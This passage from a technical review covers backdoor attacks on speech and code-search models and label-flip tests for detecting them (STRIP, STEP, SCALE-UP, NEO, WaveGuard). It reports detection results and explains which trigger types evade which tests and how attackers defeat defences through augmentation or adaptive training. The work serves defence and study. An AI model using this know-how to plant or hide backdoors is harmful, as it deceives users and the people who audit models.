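MT4DP's results also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. In one attack on the BiRNN model, the attacker's pattern was a piece of code that does nothing, and the word was "file". MT4DP flagged 83% of the poisoned queries and 17% of the clean ones. In another attack on the same type of model, the pattern was a renamed variable or function, and the word was "data". MT4DP flagged 19% of the poisoned queries and 20% of the clean ones, so the relation did not detect that backdoor. Even the better results may slightly overstate how well MT4DP works, because Chen and colleagues chose the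 weights 0.7 and 0.3 for their performance on the same three kinds of attack.

Using both rewritten queries worked much better than using either alone. On CodeBERT, the average F1 was 27.3% with both, 15.5% with only the mask, and 16.7% with only the synonym. Either one alone did worse than flagging everything. The score multiplies the two movements, so a piece of code scores highly only if both changes move it. As in Lily, requiring two warning signs removes many false alarms.

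Pooling results over many queries also gave much stronger evidence than a flag on any single query. In one test where "file" was the attacker's word, MT4DP flagged 63 of the 100 queries selected for "file". The next highest count was 37, for "string", and the lowest was 1, for "given". A count for "file" in a clean model would strengthen the evidence further, because the wide range among the other words suggests that some are harder to replace without changing the meaning.

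### What this predicts for speech

The program test had two advantages over the code-search test. A program usually makes the same system calls for every wrong password, so two inputs without a trigger seldom produce different behavior. When a trigger works, the program does something plainly different, such as starting a shell. A learned model responds to every change of wording, and the code-search backdoors shifted the rankings only slightly, so removing a trigger leaves little change for a tester to detect. After the attacks, the code containing the attacker's pattern ranked on average 18% of the way down the list for BiRNN, 32% for CodeT5 and 36% for CodeBERT.

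Speech models should fall between programs and code-search models. Like code-search models, they sometimes respond to harmless changes. However, small changes in a model's scores that would reorder a ranking often leave a label the same, and many speech triggers succeed almost every time, so disabling one should usually change the label. An invariance relation should therefore separate triggered from benign recordings better than MT4DP separates queries, if the alteration disables the trigger and leaves the speech recognisable. The results should still vary between models and attacks, as they did in code search.

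That condition is harder to meet in speech. ROSA usually compares a triggering input with a saved input that has no trigger, because triggers are rare. MT4DP removes the suspect word completely. A speech tester makes the altered copy from a recording that contains the trigger, and if the trigger survives the alteration, the label stays the same and the relation holds.

Neither study tried a change relation, under which that unchanged label would be suspicious. *BDMMT* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2023) did treat unusual stability as evidence of a trigger, but it mutated the language model instead of the input, which requires access to the model. A tester who sees only labels has to alter the recording to look for the same stability.

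## Mixing in other speech: a test for triggers that survive too much

Mixing a second person's speech into a suspicious recording tests the change relation. The label should change, so an unchanged label is a warning sign. The idea comes from image security, where *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) overlaid suspicious pictures with random clean ones.

### From overlaid pictures to overlaid speech

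One of their examples is a model that reads handwritten digits and has a backdoor that makes it answer "7" when a small square appears in the bottom-right corner. The researchers blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's answers varied. When they added the square to the same 8 and repeated the blends, the model answered "7" every time.

STRIP measures this difference with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels and low when it is nearly certain of one. For a single altered copy, the entropy is

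*H* = −Σ *yᵢ* log₂ *yᵢ*,

where *yᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to label *i*. The recording's score is the average of *H* over all its copies, and a low score is suspicious.

Suppose a tester makes three mixed copies of a benign recording of "four". The model splits its probability 50/50 between two digits on the first copy, 50/25/25 between three digits on the second, and 90/10 between two digits on the third. The entropies are 1, 1.5 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.99. If the recording carries a trigger and the model gives "seven" a probability of 99.9% on every copy, the average is about 0.01 bits. The tester can set the threshold without any triggered recordings. For an expected false-alarm rate of, say, 3%, the tester scores a batch of benign recordings and chooses the value that 3% of them fall below.

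This formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not whether the copies agree. If the model labelled the three copies "four", "nine" and "two" with complete confidence, the average entropy would be zero and the recording would look triggered, even though the labels differ. The formula also doesn't work with hard-label access. A bare label counts as a probability of 100%, so every copy has an entropy of zero, and the tester has to count flips instead.

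STRIP missed no triggered images in tests on photographs of objects and traffic signs when its false-alarm rate was set to 1%. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) then extended it to text and speech as STRIP-ViTA in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*. Their speech models recognised the ten spoken digits, and the trigger was a stretch of random noise. They overlaid each test recording with 100 others.

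With the false-alarm rate set at 3%, the test missed 5.30% of triggered recordings on the first network, which is one-dimensional. Excluding missed recordings that had not fooled the model lowers this to 3.55%. On the second network, which takes a spectrogram as input, the test missed 5.45% by either count. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% raised the miss rate to 9.85% on the first network and 9.35% on the second.

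A random overlay doesn't always conflict with the content of the recording. Among ten digits, about one overlay in ten contains the same digit as the recording, so an unchanged label on that copy is little evidence of a trigger. The problem is worse with fewer labels. In a test on a model that labelled film reviews positive or negative, Gao and colleagues replaced words in each review with words from other reviews. When they took the new words only from reviews of the opposite class, misses fell from 10.3% to 2.05% at the same false-alarm setting. The same precaution should help with a speech model that only accepts or rejects a speaker.

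The overlay's loudness also matters because STRIP-ViTA adds the two recordings together without adjusting their levels. A loud overlay can drown out a quiet recording, and a quiet overlay may barely change a loud one. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) fixed this by scaling every overlay to a tenth of the recording's power, or 10 decibels lower. Xin and Lv tested three added sounds as triggers on two sets of spoken words. At a 1% false-alarm setting, the share of triggered recordings missed ranged from 0% to 16.1%.

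Much of this variation came from the model. With an environmental noise as the trigger, the test missed 1.5% of triggered recordings on a convolutional network and 16.1% on a recurrent one trained on the same commands. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on both. A high success rate on unmixed recordings therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's outputs for triggered and benign recordings will differ once the tester mixes in other speech.

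### An experiment with seven triggers

These speech tests used only added sounds as triggers. Wang and colleagues tried a wider range in *STEP*. They trained models to identify which of 251 speakers was talking, using about 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings. The models were x-vector networks, which condense a recording of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the voice. According to the paper, the test recordings came from LibriSpeech's standard test set, but that set contains different speakers, so the researchers presumably held back some recordings of the original 251.

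They reproduced seven attacks, poisoning 20% of the training data. The attacks succeeded 98.56% of the time on average, from 95.80% for PBSM to 100% for three others. That poisoning rate is high. Schoof and colleagues used 10% and 5% for their emotional triggers, and found that the attack succeeded less often at the lower rate, in one case only 45.2% of the time. Heavy poisoning may therefore make the model associate a trigger more strongly with the label, which would make the trigger easier to detect by mixing.

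Wang and colleagues mix each suspicious recording *x* with a random benign recording *x*_rand using the formula

*x̃* = *αx* + (1 − *α*)*x*_rand,

where *α* is between 0 and 1. If both recordings are equally loud and *α* is 0.5, the two voices are equally loud in the mixture. If *α* is 0.7, the suspicious recording has about five times the power of the other. The smaller *α* is, the less of the original speech the model can use.

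The researchers chose three values of *α* and drew five random recordings for each, making 15 mixed copies. For each value, they recorded the flip rate, which is the share of the five copies whose label differed from that of the unmixed recording. They call the three rates together the flip curve. A benign recording might have a curve of 20%, 60% and 100% as the second voice gets louder, while one with a robust trigger might have 0%, 0% and 20%. A detector trained only on the curves of benign recordings then scores how unusual a new curve is. The paper doesn't report the three values of *α*, so another team could not reproduce the mixtures exactly.

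### What mixing detects and misses

Wang and colleagues also ran STRIP on the same seven attacks, using ten mixed copies of each recording and the model's probabilities. The table compares STRIP with their flip curve used alone. The paper gives exact flip-curve results for four of the attacks.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP AUROC | STRIP EER | Flip curve AUROC | Flip curve EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
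| SineTone | Steady tone | 99.97% | 0.77% | 99.84% | 0.94% |
| Natural | Environmental sound | 100.00% | 0.12% | 99.86% | 0.30% |
| Ultrasonic | Very high tone | 99.97% | 0.52% | not stated | not stated |
| PBSM | Raised pitch and a short added sound | 91.61% | 14.51% | not stated | not stated |
| JingleBack | Musical effect on the whole recording | 88.42% | 18.97% | not stated | not stated |
| EmoBack | Emotional prosody | 76.56% | 29.67% | 56.61% | 45.30% |
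| TrojanRoom | Room echo | 76.23% | 30.19% | 58.13% | 43.91% |

Mixing detects the three added sounds almost perfectly. For the tone and the environmental sound, counting flips works nearly as well as using probabilities, so a tester with only hard-label access loses very little.

For emotional prosody and room echo, the flip curve is only slightly better than guessing, even though the emotional trigger succeeded every time on unmixed recordings and the room echo 97.90% of the time. Both triggers come close to the case where *c* equals *s*, in which mixing changes the labels of triggered and benign recordings equally often.

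PBSM falls in between, possibly because its short added sound survives mixing better than its change of pitch. JingleBack is harder to explain because its guitar effects add no separate sound, yet STRIP still ranked the triggered recording as more suspicious in 88% of pairs.

Schoof and colleagues had already found that STRIP-ViTA worked badly against emotional triggers in their own backdoored speaker identification models, in English and Chinese. Even when they let one of the two error rates rise to 25% or 50%, the other stayed high. Their paper swaps Gao and colleagues' definitions of false acceptance and false rejection, so it is unclear which rate they set, but the test would be impractical either way. A sad voice was slightly easier to detect as a trigger than a neutral one.

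### Why added sounds survive

The mixing formula explains much of this pattern. Suppose a triggered recording consists of a voice *v* and an added sound *t*, so that *x* = *v* + *t*. The mixture is then

*x̃* = [*αv* + (1 − *α*)*x*_rand] + *αt*.

The part in brackets is an ordinary mixture of two benign recordings, and the model receives this mixture with a quieter copy of the trigger on top. It learned to respond to the trigger whatever speech came with it, so changing the speech makes little difference unless the new voice covers up the trigger. A steady tone is hard to cover up because all its energy is at one frequency, and an ultrasonic tone is higher in frequency than nearly all speech.

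An attacker who plays a trigger through a loudspeaker needs it to work when mixed with other speech. The attacker in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models* doesn't know what the victim will say and can't time the sound to match it, so the paper requires a trigger that works over almost any recording, the property that mixing exposes.

A room's echo behaves differently. If *h* ∗ *v* stands for the voice after it has passed through the attacker's room, the mixture is

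*x̃* = *α*(*h* ∗ *v*) + (1 − *α*)*x*_rand.

As in the earlier worked example, only the first voice carries the echo, so the mixture doesn't resemble the triggered recordings from training. Emotional prosody has a similar weakness, because mixing a sad voice with a cheerful one doesn't make a sad recording. Schoof and colleagues also suggest that a tone has fixed properties that remain detectable after mixing, while the form of an emotional or stylistic trigger depends on the speech that carries it.

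However, some triggers that change the whole recording survive. In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) pass speech through a filter that delays some frequencies more than others without changing how loud they are. Their settings delay frequencies around 4 kHz by about 12 milliseconds and the lowest frequencies by about a tenth of a millisecond. They poisoned 5% of the data for a model that identifies 251 LibriSpeech speakers, then measured how well the model and the attack worked with other sounds in the background.

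| Background sound | Accuracy on benign recordings | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Speech, 20 dB quieter | 88.2% | 99.0% |
| Speech, 5 dB quieter | 49.2% | 88.2% |
| Music, 5 dB quieter | 28.7% | 97.0% |

With the louder speech, 49.2% of benign recordings had the right label after mixing, and at most another 1.1% can have kept a wrong one, so the share that kept their labels, *c*, was at most 50.3%. The trigger still determined the label about 88% of the time, so triggered recordings were more stable by at least 38 points. The same calculation gives a gap of at least 10 points for the quieter speech and 67 for the music. A tester looking for this trigger would therefore do better with a loud overlay than a quiet one, and better with music than with speech.

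A room's echo is also a filter, so the mixture formula has the same form for both triggers and can't explain why only one survives. The delay may survive because it is concentrated in a narrow band around 4 kHz, where the second voice is often quiet. The different results may also reflect the different models and poisoning rates used in the two experiments. Whether a trigger is an added sound or a change to the whole recording gives a useful first guess about whether it will survive mixing, but a tester can't rely on it.

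### Why STRIP does better on echo and emotion

STRIP's AUROC is about 20 points higher than the flip curve's for emotional prosody and 18 points higher for room echo, although both tests mix in other speech. One likely reason is that STRIP uses probabilities. Suppose a mixed copy of a benign recording keeps its label, but the model gives that label a probability of only 40% and splits the rest evenly between two other speakers. A mixed copy of a triggered recording also keeps its label, at 90%, with the other 10% going to one speaker. A tester who sees only labels can't distinguish the two copies because neither label flips, but their entropies are 1.57 and 0.47 bits, so STRIP can separate them.

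The flip curve also compares each copy's label with the original one, while STRIP doesn't. If an echo fails after mixing and the model confidently names the second speaker instead, STRIP treats that confidence as suspicious, while the flip curve records a change of label, as it would for a benign recording. The two tests may also have mixed in the second voice at different volumes. STRIP used 10 copies, while the flip curve used 15, five at each of three strengths. With five copies, a flip rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, which may hide small differences.

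The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the probabilities. To find out, a researcher could make one set of mixed copies and score it both ways.

### Triggers that depend on the speech

An attacker can also design a trigger that works only with certain speech. Gao and colleagues tested a similar backdoor for images, whose trigger was meant to work on seven of ten types of object. It succeeded on 98.20% of pictures of those seven types, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending in another picture can make the object look like a type on which the trigger fails, and the model's answers then vary as they would for a picture without the trigger.

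The entropies of triggered and benign pictures still differed, but Gao and colleagues concluded that a tester would need some triggered examples to use the difference. They left this problem open in their later study of text and speech. In speech, the equivalent would be a trigger that makes the model misidentify only a few particular speakers. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) goes further and gives every image its own trigger. It reports that these triggered images had much higher entropy under STRIP than those of other attacks.

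Weaker backdoors are also harder to detect. In the later study, Gao and colleagues ran their test on a published image model whose backdoor succeeded 97.44% of the time. When set to a 3% false-alarm rate, the test missed 7.30% of triggered images, though it had missed none in their own image models, where the attacks always succeeded. They argued that attackers want a high success rate and so will usually be detectable. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a lower success rate, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found that when the attacker deliberately weakens the link between trigger and label, the entropies of triggered inputs mix with those of clean ones.

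## Filtering, noise and echo: a test for triggers that break too easily

A tester can look for triggers that mixing misses by gently altering a recording instead of laying another voice over it. This tests the invariance relation, so a changed label is the warning sign. In a thesis on backdoors, Belluomini shows that an echo less than a millisecond behind the speech, too close for people to hear, can act as a trigger for a command recogniser and evade the mixing test STRIP-ViTA.

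### Six gentle alterations

Wang and colleagues use six kinds of alteration in *STEP*. The simplest is added noise, whose strength is usually given as a signal-to-noise ratio. At 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. Xin and Lv point out that speech withstands noise well because it is sparse. At any moment most of its energy is in a few frequency bands, so noise spread over all frequencies fills the gaps before it covers the speech.

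The second alteration makes a recording sound as if the speaker were in a particular room. The tester combines the recording *x* with the room's impulse response *h*, an operation called convolution:

*y*(*t*) = Σ *h*(*k*) *x*(*t* − *k*).

Here *h*(*k*) is the strength of the reflection that arrives *k* samples late. If a single wall reflects half the sound after 10 milliseconds, then at 16,000 samples a second *h*(0) is 1, *h*(160) is 0.5 and every other value is zero. Real rooms produce thousands of reflections. Acousticians measure how long these last as the time the sound takes to fall to a millionth of its energy. This time ranged from 0.56 to 1.97 seconds in the five rooms that Chen and colleagues used to test TrojanRoom. The words stay intelligible because the direct sound arrives first and, near the speaker, is the loudest.

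Dereverberation software removes echo, typically by estimating how much of the current sound is left over from a moment ago and subtracting it. This should leave the direct speech in place, though it can also make a voice sound slightly hollow.

Resampling discards samples and then fills them in by interpolation. Reducing a recording from 16,000 samples a second to 8,000 removes everything above 4 kHz, and restoring the original rate does not bring it back. Telephones have long carried only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, yet callers still understand each other and usually recognise familiar voices. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies directly and has nearly the same effect as resampling, so if both change the model's output for a recording, the two results are not independent evidence.

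The last alteration is a small change of speed. This usually shortens or stretches the whole waveform, so playing a recording 10% faster also raises every frequency by 10%. The words stay clear because people naturally speak at different rates and pitches. But pitch also helps a model tell voices apart, so a speed change may preserve the words for a command recogniser while altering some of the voice cues used by a speaker identification model.

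### Eleven yes-or-no results

Wang and colleagues apply these alterations at 11 fixed settings and record whether each one flips the label (1) or not (0). They do not list the settings, such as how loud the noise is or where the filter cuts off. A benign recording might produce 00000000100 and a triggered one 00111000000. As with the flip curves, a detector trained only on benign recordings then scores how unusual the pattern is. The detector, a one-class support vector machine, can treat up to about 5% of its training recordings as outliers.

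The test can work even for a trigger that breaks under only a few of the 11 settings. Suppose each setting flipped 5% of benign recordings, independently of the others. Only 1.5% of benign recordings would then flip under three or more settings, so a trigger that broke under just three would stand out. The real figure would be higher than 1.5% because flips cluster in the same difficult recordings.

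Wang and colleagues give exact figures for this branch alone on three of their seven attacks. The last column repeats the earlier results for mixing.

| Trigger | Distortion AUROC | Distortion EER | Mixing AUROC (flip curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional prosody (EmoBack) | 94.37% | 6.60% | 56.61% |
| Room echo (TrojanRoom) | 94.04% | 6.56% | 58.13% |
| Steady tone (SineTone) | 89.52% | 17.47% | 99.84% |

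The echo and prosody triggers, which mixing barely detected, are now easier to catch than the tone, which mixing caught almost perfectly. The difference between *c* and *s* predicts this pattern if the echo and prosody triggers survive these alterations less often than speech does.

A test with only yes-or-no results and a 6.60% error rate in each direction would have an AUROC of 93.40%. The distortion branch does only one point better on emotional prosody and 0.6 points better on room echo, so its finer ranking of recordings adds little. Most triggered recordings seem to fall on one side of the threshold, while the rest score much like benign ones. A tester who raised the threshold to get far fewer false alarms could therefore lose a large share of the detections. The tone's scores are more graded, since a yes-or-no test with its error rate would have an AUROC of 82.53%, seven points below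 the actual figure.

Wang and colleagues report no results for individual alterations and no raw flip rates for benign or triggered recordings. Readers can therefore only infer from physics and other experiments which alteration exposed which trigger.

### What each alteration should break

A filter can remove an added sound only if the sound lies outside the frequencies that the filter keeps. Xin and Lv argue that attackers often choose such sounds because people are less likely to notice them. Their method for cleaning triggered recordings divides each one into small cells of time and frequency, keeps the cells where speech is stronger than the trigger, and silences the rest. A low-pass filter is a cruder version that silences every cell above one frequency. It removes an ultrasonic tone but keeps one at 1 kHz, as in the earlier worked example.

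Room echo does little to a steady tone. Every reflection of a 1 kHz tone is also a 1 kHz tone, so they add up to the same tone with a different loudness and timing. The echo can break the trigger only if the reflections nearly cancel at the microphone. This happens in real rooms, and may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found that backdoors with a half-second 1 kHz tone succeeded much less often when they played the recordings through a loudspeaker. A change of speed should break the trigger more reliably. A 10% increase moves the tone to 1.1 kHz, where the model may not have learned to respond to it. Echo removal could also weaken a tone by treating a steady sound as a lingering reflection. Only a few of the 11 settings are likely to work on the tone, so its lower score is not surprising.

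An echo trigger is more exposed to a second echo. If *h*₁ is the attacker's room and *h*₂ is the tester's, the altered recording of a voice *v* is

*h*₂ ∗ (*h*₁ ∗ *v*) = (*h*₂ ∗ *h*₁) ∗ *v*.

The first echo is still present, but the model receives speech that seems to come from a single room with the response *h*₂ ∗ *h*₁. This response doesn't match that of the attacker's room or anything else the model learned to associate with the attacker's label.

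The same should be true of Belluomini's very short echo. A copy that arrives half a millisecond late partly cancels the speech at 1, 3, 5 and 7 kHz and reinforces it at the frequencies between, which gives the model a regular pattern of dips to learn. A room's reflections add many irregular dips. A filter at 4 kHz would leave the dips at 1 and 3 kHz, so it might not break the trigger.

### The attacker's echo in the wrong room

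Chen and colleagues measured how well TrojanRoom's trigger works outside the room it was designed for. They trained a model for each of several rooms, then tested it on speech with another room's echo. When the rooms matched, the attack on a ten-command recogniser succeeded between 89.0% and 96.3% of the time across the five original rooms, and the attack on a 100-speaker model always succeeded. Averaging their results over every mismatched pair of those rooms gives a success rate of about 20% for both models. When the two rooms were similar in size and materials, the attack succeeded 36.7% to 68.8% of the time for commands and 41.7% to 91.7% for speakers. Within a single room, adding or removing chairs made little difference, but rearranging all the furniture greatly reduced the success rate.

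These experiments replaced one room's echo with another's, whereas a tester adds a second echo on top of the first. If the effect is similar, *s* would be about 20%. If we also guess that *c* is 90%, triggered recordings would flip 70 percentage points more often than benign ones, and one altered copy would give an AUROC of 85%. Using several echo settings could plausibly raise that to the 94% that Wang and colleagues report. A tester who chose a room like the attacker's would do worse.

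Filtering was far less effective. Chen and colleagues narrowed the recordings' frequency range in steps, down to 500 Hz to 3 kHz, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time on commands and 99% on speakers. When *s* is 99%, *c* can exceed it by at most one point, so the filter can't expose the trigger as fragile in the speaker model. The earlier worked example used an invented echo trigger that broke under a low-pass filter, and the real one is more robust. Reducing the sampling rate weakened the real trigger but also lowered accuracy on benign speech, which again leaves little difference to detect. *STEP* therefore probably detected the trigger mainly through its two echo alterations, unless its copy of the trigger was less robust than the original.

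Chen and colleagues also tried echo cancellation, which adjusts a filter until its output matches the echoed sound. It suppressed the trigger and spared benign speech when the benign speaker was close to the microphone, but it damaged benign speech recorded from farther away. The method also needs a clean copy of the speech for comparison, which a tester does not have.

Wang and colleagues cite a second attack, *TrojanModel* (2023), as early evidence of fragility. It targets speech-to-text systems and uses an unsuspicious sound, such as background music, as its trigger. They say low-pass filtering and resampling neutralise it, but it also works through a loudspeaker and a microphone, so the trigger must tolerate some echo and noise. Chen and colleagues tested TrojanRoom against several detectors, including two that look for signs of replayed speech, which had equal error rates of 42.34% and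 39.35%. None of these detectors altered a suspicious recording to see whether its label flipped. The two attacks show that *s* can fall, but a test based on label flips also needs *c* to stay high.

### Why would an emotional voice break?

The result for emotional prosody is harder to explain. Low-pass filtering and resampling leave the rise and fall of the voice, its pace and its pauses almost untouched, and these carry much of the emotion. A speed change affects pitch and pace together, but a 10% change is well within the normal variation of a sad speaker. Echo fills in pauses and blurs sudden changes of loudness, and noise hides the quietest parts of the speech. These effects might break a trigger that depends on fine details of delivery.

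Alternatively, the model may never have learned the emotion. Schoof and colleagues used genuine emotional speech, but Wang and colleagues used LibriSpeech, which has no sad or angry version of each sentence. They describe their trigger as a "prosodic modification", so they presumably altered the readings with software. Software that changes a voice usually leaves faint traces in the sound. These traces would be more consistent across recordings than the emotion, so a model could learn them as the trigger. Mild noise or filtering might then erase the traces and leave the emotion intact.

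The published results don't show which explanation is right, but results for each alteration would help. If the labels flipped mainly under echo and speed changes, the model probably relied on delivery, whereas flips mainly under filtering and resampling would mean it probably relied on traces of the software. This matters when defending a real system, because an attacker who speaks sadly leaves no such traces. *You Are the Trigger* states that triggers based on properties of the speech itself are robust to filters. That may be true of a natural emotional voice, even though *STEP* detected its own version with an AUROC of 94%.

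### An older test for a different attack

Researchers used the invariance relation to detect adversarial examples in speech before they applied it to backdoors. An adversarial example is a recording with a small disturbance that makes an untampered model produce the wrong output. The test in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The two should largely agree for benign speech, but they may differ for an adversarial example, because the disturbance works on the recording as a whole and cutting the recording short may disrupt it.

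*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) compares the transcripts of a whole recording before and after an alteration. It measures the change by the character error rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. In one example, an attacker made the model transcribe a recording of "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about" as "browse to evil dot com". After filtering, the model returned "srown to withe cot gom". About 45% of the characters had changed, which is enough to raise suspicion even though the filter did not recover the original sentence.

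The test worked well against attacks that aimed for a chosen phrase. Hussain and colleagues tried five alterations on three such attacks, with 100 pairs of recordings for each attack, and the AUROC was between 93% and 100%. It was between 91% and 97% for a fourth attack, which resembles a trigger more closely because it adds the same disturbance to every recording. These scores don't necessarily mean that reusable disturbances are harder to break. Hussain and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the attack's aim, which was only to garble the transcript, so there was less change to detect when it failed.

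They also found that most alterations worked best at medium strength. Weak ones left the disturbance in place, and strong ones damaged benign speech too. In the terms used for triggers, a weak alteration leaves *s* high and a strong one makes *c* low, so *c* − *s* is small in both cases.

These scores don't carry over to backdoors because the two attacks work differently. An attacker usually computes an adversarial disturbance for one recording and one fixed model, adjusting thousands of audio samples until the output changes. Small changes to the recording can reverse that change. A backdoor trigger works because the model itself has been altered. The model was trained on the trigger with many voices and sentences, and it may also have learned to recognise it in poor conditions.

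### Triggers that training makes tougher

Developers often add noise and room echo to training recordings, a practice called data augmentation, so that a model will cope with real conditions. The effect on a trigger should depend on which recordings are augmented. If triggered recordings are, the model learns to respond to the trigger despite noise, and *s* rises. If only benign recordings are, the model learns to ignore noise and unfamiliar echoes, which raises *c* and may make the trigger work only in its exact original form. Both effects are inferences, but TrojanRoom fits the second. Chen and colleagues added echoes from many real rooms to benign recordings but only simulated echoes of the attacker's room to triggered ones, which may help to explain why the trigger worked so poorly outside that room.

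In *STEP*, Wang and colleagues inserted the triggers and then trained with what they call standard data augmentation, so the triggered recordings were presumably augmented too. They don't say what the augmentation consisted of. If it included noise, echo and speed changes, the triggers stayed fragile even after training with those alterations, and the results are stronger than they look. If it didn't, an attacker might be able to evade the distortion branch by adding those alterations to the poisoned recordings. Li and colleagues evaded their own image defence in this way.

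Some attackers have a reason to make triggers that survive filtering, noise and echo even if they have never heard of this test. The triggers in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* have to survive playback and recording on ordinary devices, which involves noise, echo and the loss of some frequencies. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) reports success rates of more than 98.2% for digital recordings and more than 81.0% for recordings played through the air. It also reports that the attack gets past defences based on audio processing.

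Making a signal robust to one alteration does not necessarily protect it from others. One of the attacks in *WaveGuard* used simulated rooms to make its adversarial recordings survive playback. The attack succeeded only 47% of the time, and resampling and filtering still separated its recordings from benign ones almost perfectly. A tester therefore has an advantage if the attacker can't predict the alterations. But attackers can sometimes predict them. Hussain and colleagues describe later work that fooled the temporal test every time by including several possible cutting points when computing the disturbance.

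Hussain and colleagues then gave an attacker full knowledge of their test, and two alterations held up best. One reduces the sound to a coarse measure of its energy at the frequencies that matter to human hearing, then rebuilds the waveform from that. The other rebuilds the speech from a simple mathematical model of the vocal tract. Both make it hard for an attacker to hide a disturbance in what remains. An echo trigger doesn't need to be hidden there, because it shapes the speech itself. When Chen and colleagues applied the first alteration to TrojanRoom, it had almost no effect on the attack against the speaker model, and the attack on commands still succeeded 73.25% of the time.

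The trigger in *You Are the Trigger* is the speaker's voice, so it is also part of the speech itself. The attack on Whisper succeeded 90.2% of the time, and the paper reports that it also works on recordings with common kinds of acoustic degradation. Voice anonymisation, which disguises the speaker and keeps the words, made the backdoor activate less often, so it may be a better alteration for exposing this trigger. However, an attacker who prepared for anonymisation still evaded it.

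## Image-model tests that failed on audio

Wang and colleagues also ran three tests designed for image models, SCALE-UP, NEO and TeCo, on their seven speech attacks. Like the speech tests, all three alter the input and need only the predicted labels. SCALE-UP and NEO did no better than guessing, while TeCo usually ranked benign recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

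| Attack | SCALE-UP | NEO | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | 50.05% | 48.91% | 8.82% |
| PBSM | 50.00% | 49.82% | 16.40% |
| EmoBack | 50.01% | 50.16% | 13.02% |
| JingleBack | 50.00% | 50.17% | 21.04% |
| Natural | 50.00% | 50.14% | 10.34% |
| TrojanRoom | 50.01% | 50.44% | 4.77% |
| Ultrasonic | 49.99% | 47.27% | 85.36% |
| Average | 50.01% | 49.56% | 22.82% |

### SCALE-UP: amplifying the input

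*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every pixel value in a picture by several factors, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and checks whether the label stays the same. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the test cuts anything above 1 back to 1. At a factor of 11, every value above about 0.09 reaches the maximum, and most of the picture's detail disappears. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, which is 100% minus the flip rate. A high score is suspicious, so this is a change relation.

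Earlier work had found that making a trigger brighter did not weaken it and sometimes strengthened it. A tester doesn't know where the trigger is, so Guo and colleagues brightened the whole picture. In backdoored models, confidence in the original label fell for benign pictures but stayed fairly steady for triggered ones. In a clean model, it fell for both. Guo and colleagues also proved, for a simplified kind of model, that the attacker's label survives any amplification as the number of poisoned training pictures approaches the number of benign ones. Real attackers poison far fewer, but the test still worked when only 0.4% of the training pictures were poisoned. Its AUROC was above 95% for the triggered pictures that fooled the model.

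Across six attacks, the average AUROC was 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 90.5% on Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs. An attacker who knew about the test could train the model to stop responding to amplified triggers, which cut the AUROC to 46.7% in one experiment. However, slight random noise then stopped the trigger from working.

For speech, Wang and colleagues multiplied the waveform by five factors between 1.2 and 2.0. They blame the failure on normalisation, a step that many speech models use to remove differences in loudness between recordings. Suppose a recording has only three samples, and the model divides each by the largest absolute value:

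Original: (0.1, −0.3, 0.2) ÷ 0.3 = (0.33, −1, 0.67)

Doubled: (0.2, −0.6, 0.4) ÷ 0.6 = (0.33, −1, 0.67)

Several kinds of normalisation can cancel a change in volume. The network then receives the same numbers for both versions of the recording, so it returns the same label whether or not there is a trigger. Many speech models, for example, use the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. Doubling the waveform adds the same amount to every logarithm, and subtracting the recording's own average removes it. Image models usually subtract an average calculated once for the whole dataset, so a brightened picture stays brighter.

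The scores fit this explanation. If no label flips, every recording scores 100% and every pair is tied, which gives an AUROC of exactly 50%. All seven results are within 0.05 points of that. NEO's results are also close to guessing but vary much more.

However, the labels might have stayed the same even without normalisation. Doubling a waveform makes it only 6 decibels louder and leaves the words and voice intact, whereas multiplying pixel values by 11 ruins a picture. After a change as mild as doubling, *c* and *s* could both be close to 100%, leaving no difference between them to detect.

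The best evidence for the normalisation explanation comes from a speaker verification system, which accepts or rejects a claimed identity. Its code did not normalise each recording, and SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 98%. But the system also used a different network, different speech data and a different attack, whose trigger is effectively a steady tone, so the comparison supports the explanation but does not isolate the cause. Training the same network with and without normalisation would be a cleaner test.

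A metamorphic test cannot reveal a backdoor if preprocessing turns the follow-up input back into the source input, because the model receives the same input twice. For example, if a telephone service removes everything above 4 kHz from each recording, applying the same filter beforehand changes almost nothing that the model receives. Similarly, a service that trims silence removes any silence the tester adds.

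A tester with hard-label access cannot see the preprocessing, but can look for signs of it by making benign recordings much quieter. If they keep their labels even when made a hundred times quieter, the model is probably cancelling the change, and unchanged labels under this alteration are then not evidence for or against a trigger. Amplifying a recording until its peaks exceed the file format's range would be harder to cancel, because normalisation cannot restore the lost peaks. It would also be closer to what SCALE-UP does to pictures.

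### NEO: covering part of the input

*Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) introduced NEO, which covers a small square of a picture with the picture's dominant colour. This should rarely change the label of a benign picture, so it tests an invariance relation. If the square covers the trigger, the label should go back to the true class. NEO tries 400 random positions because the trigger's position is unknown.

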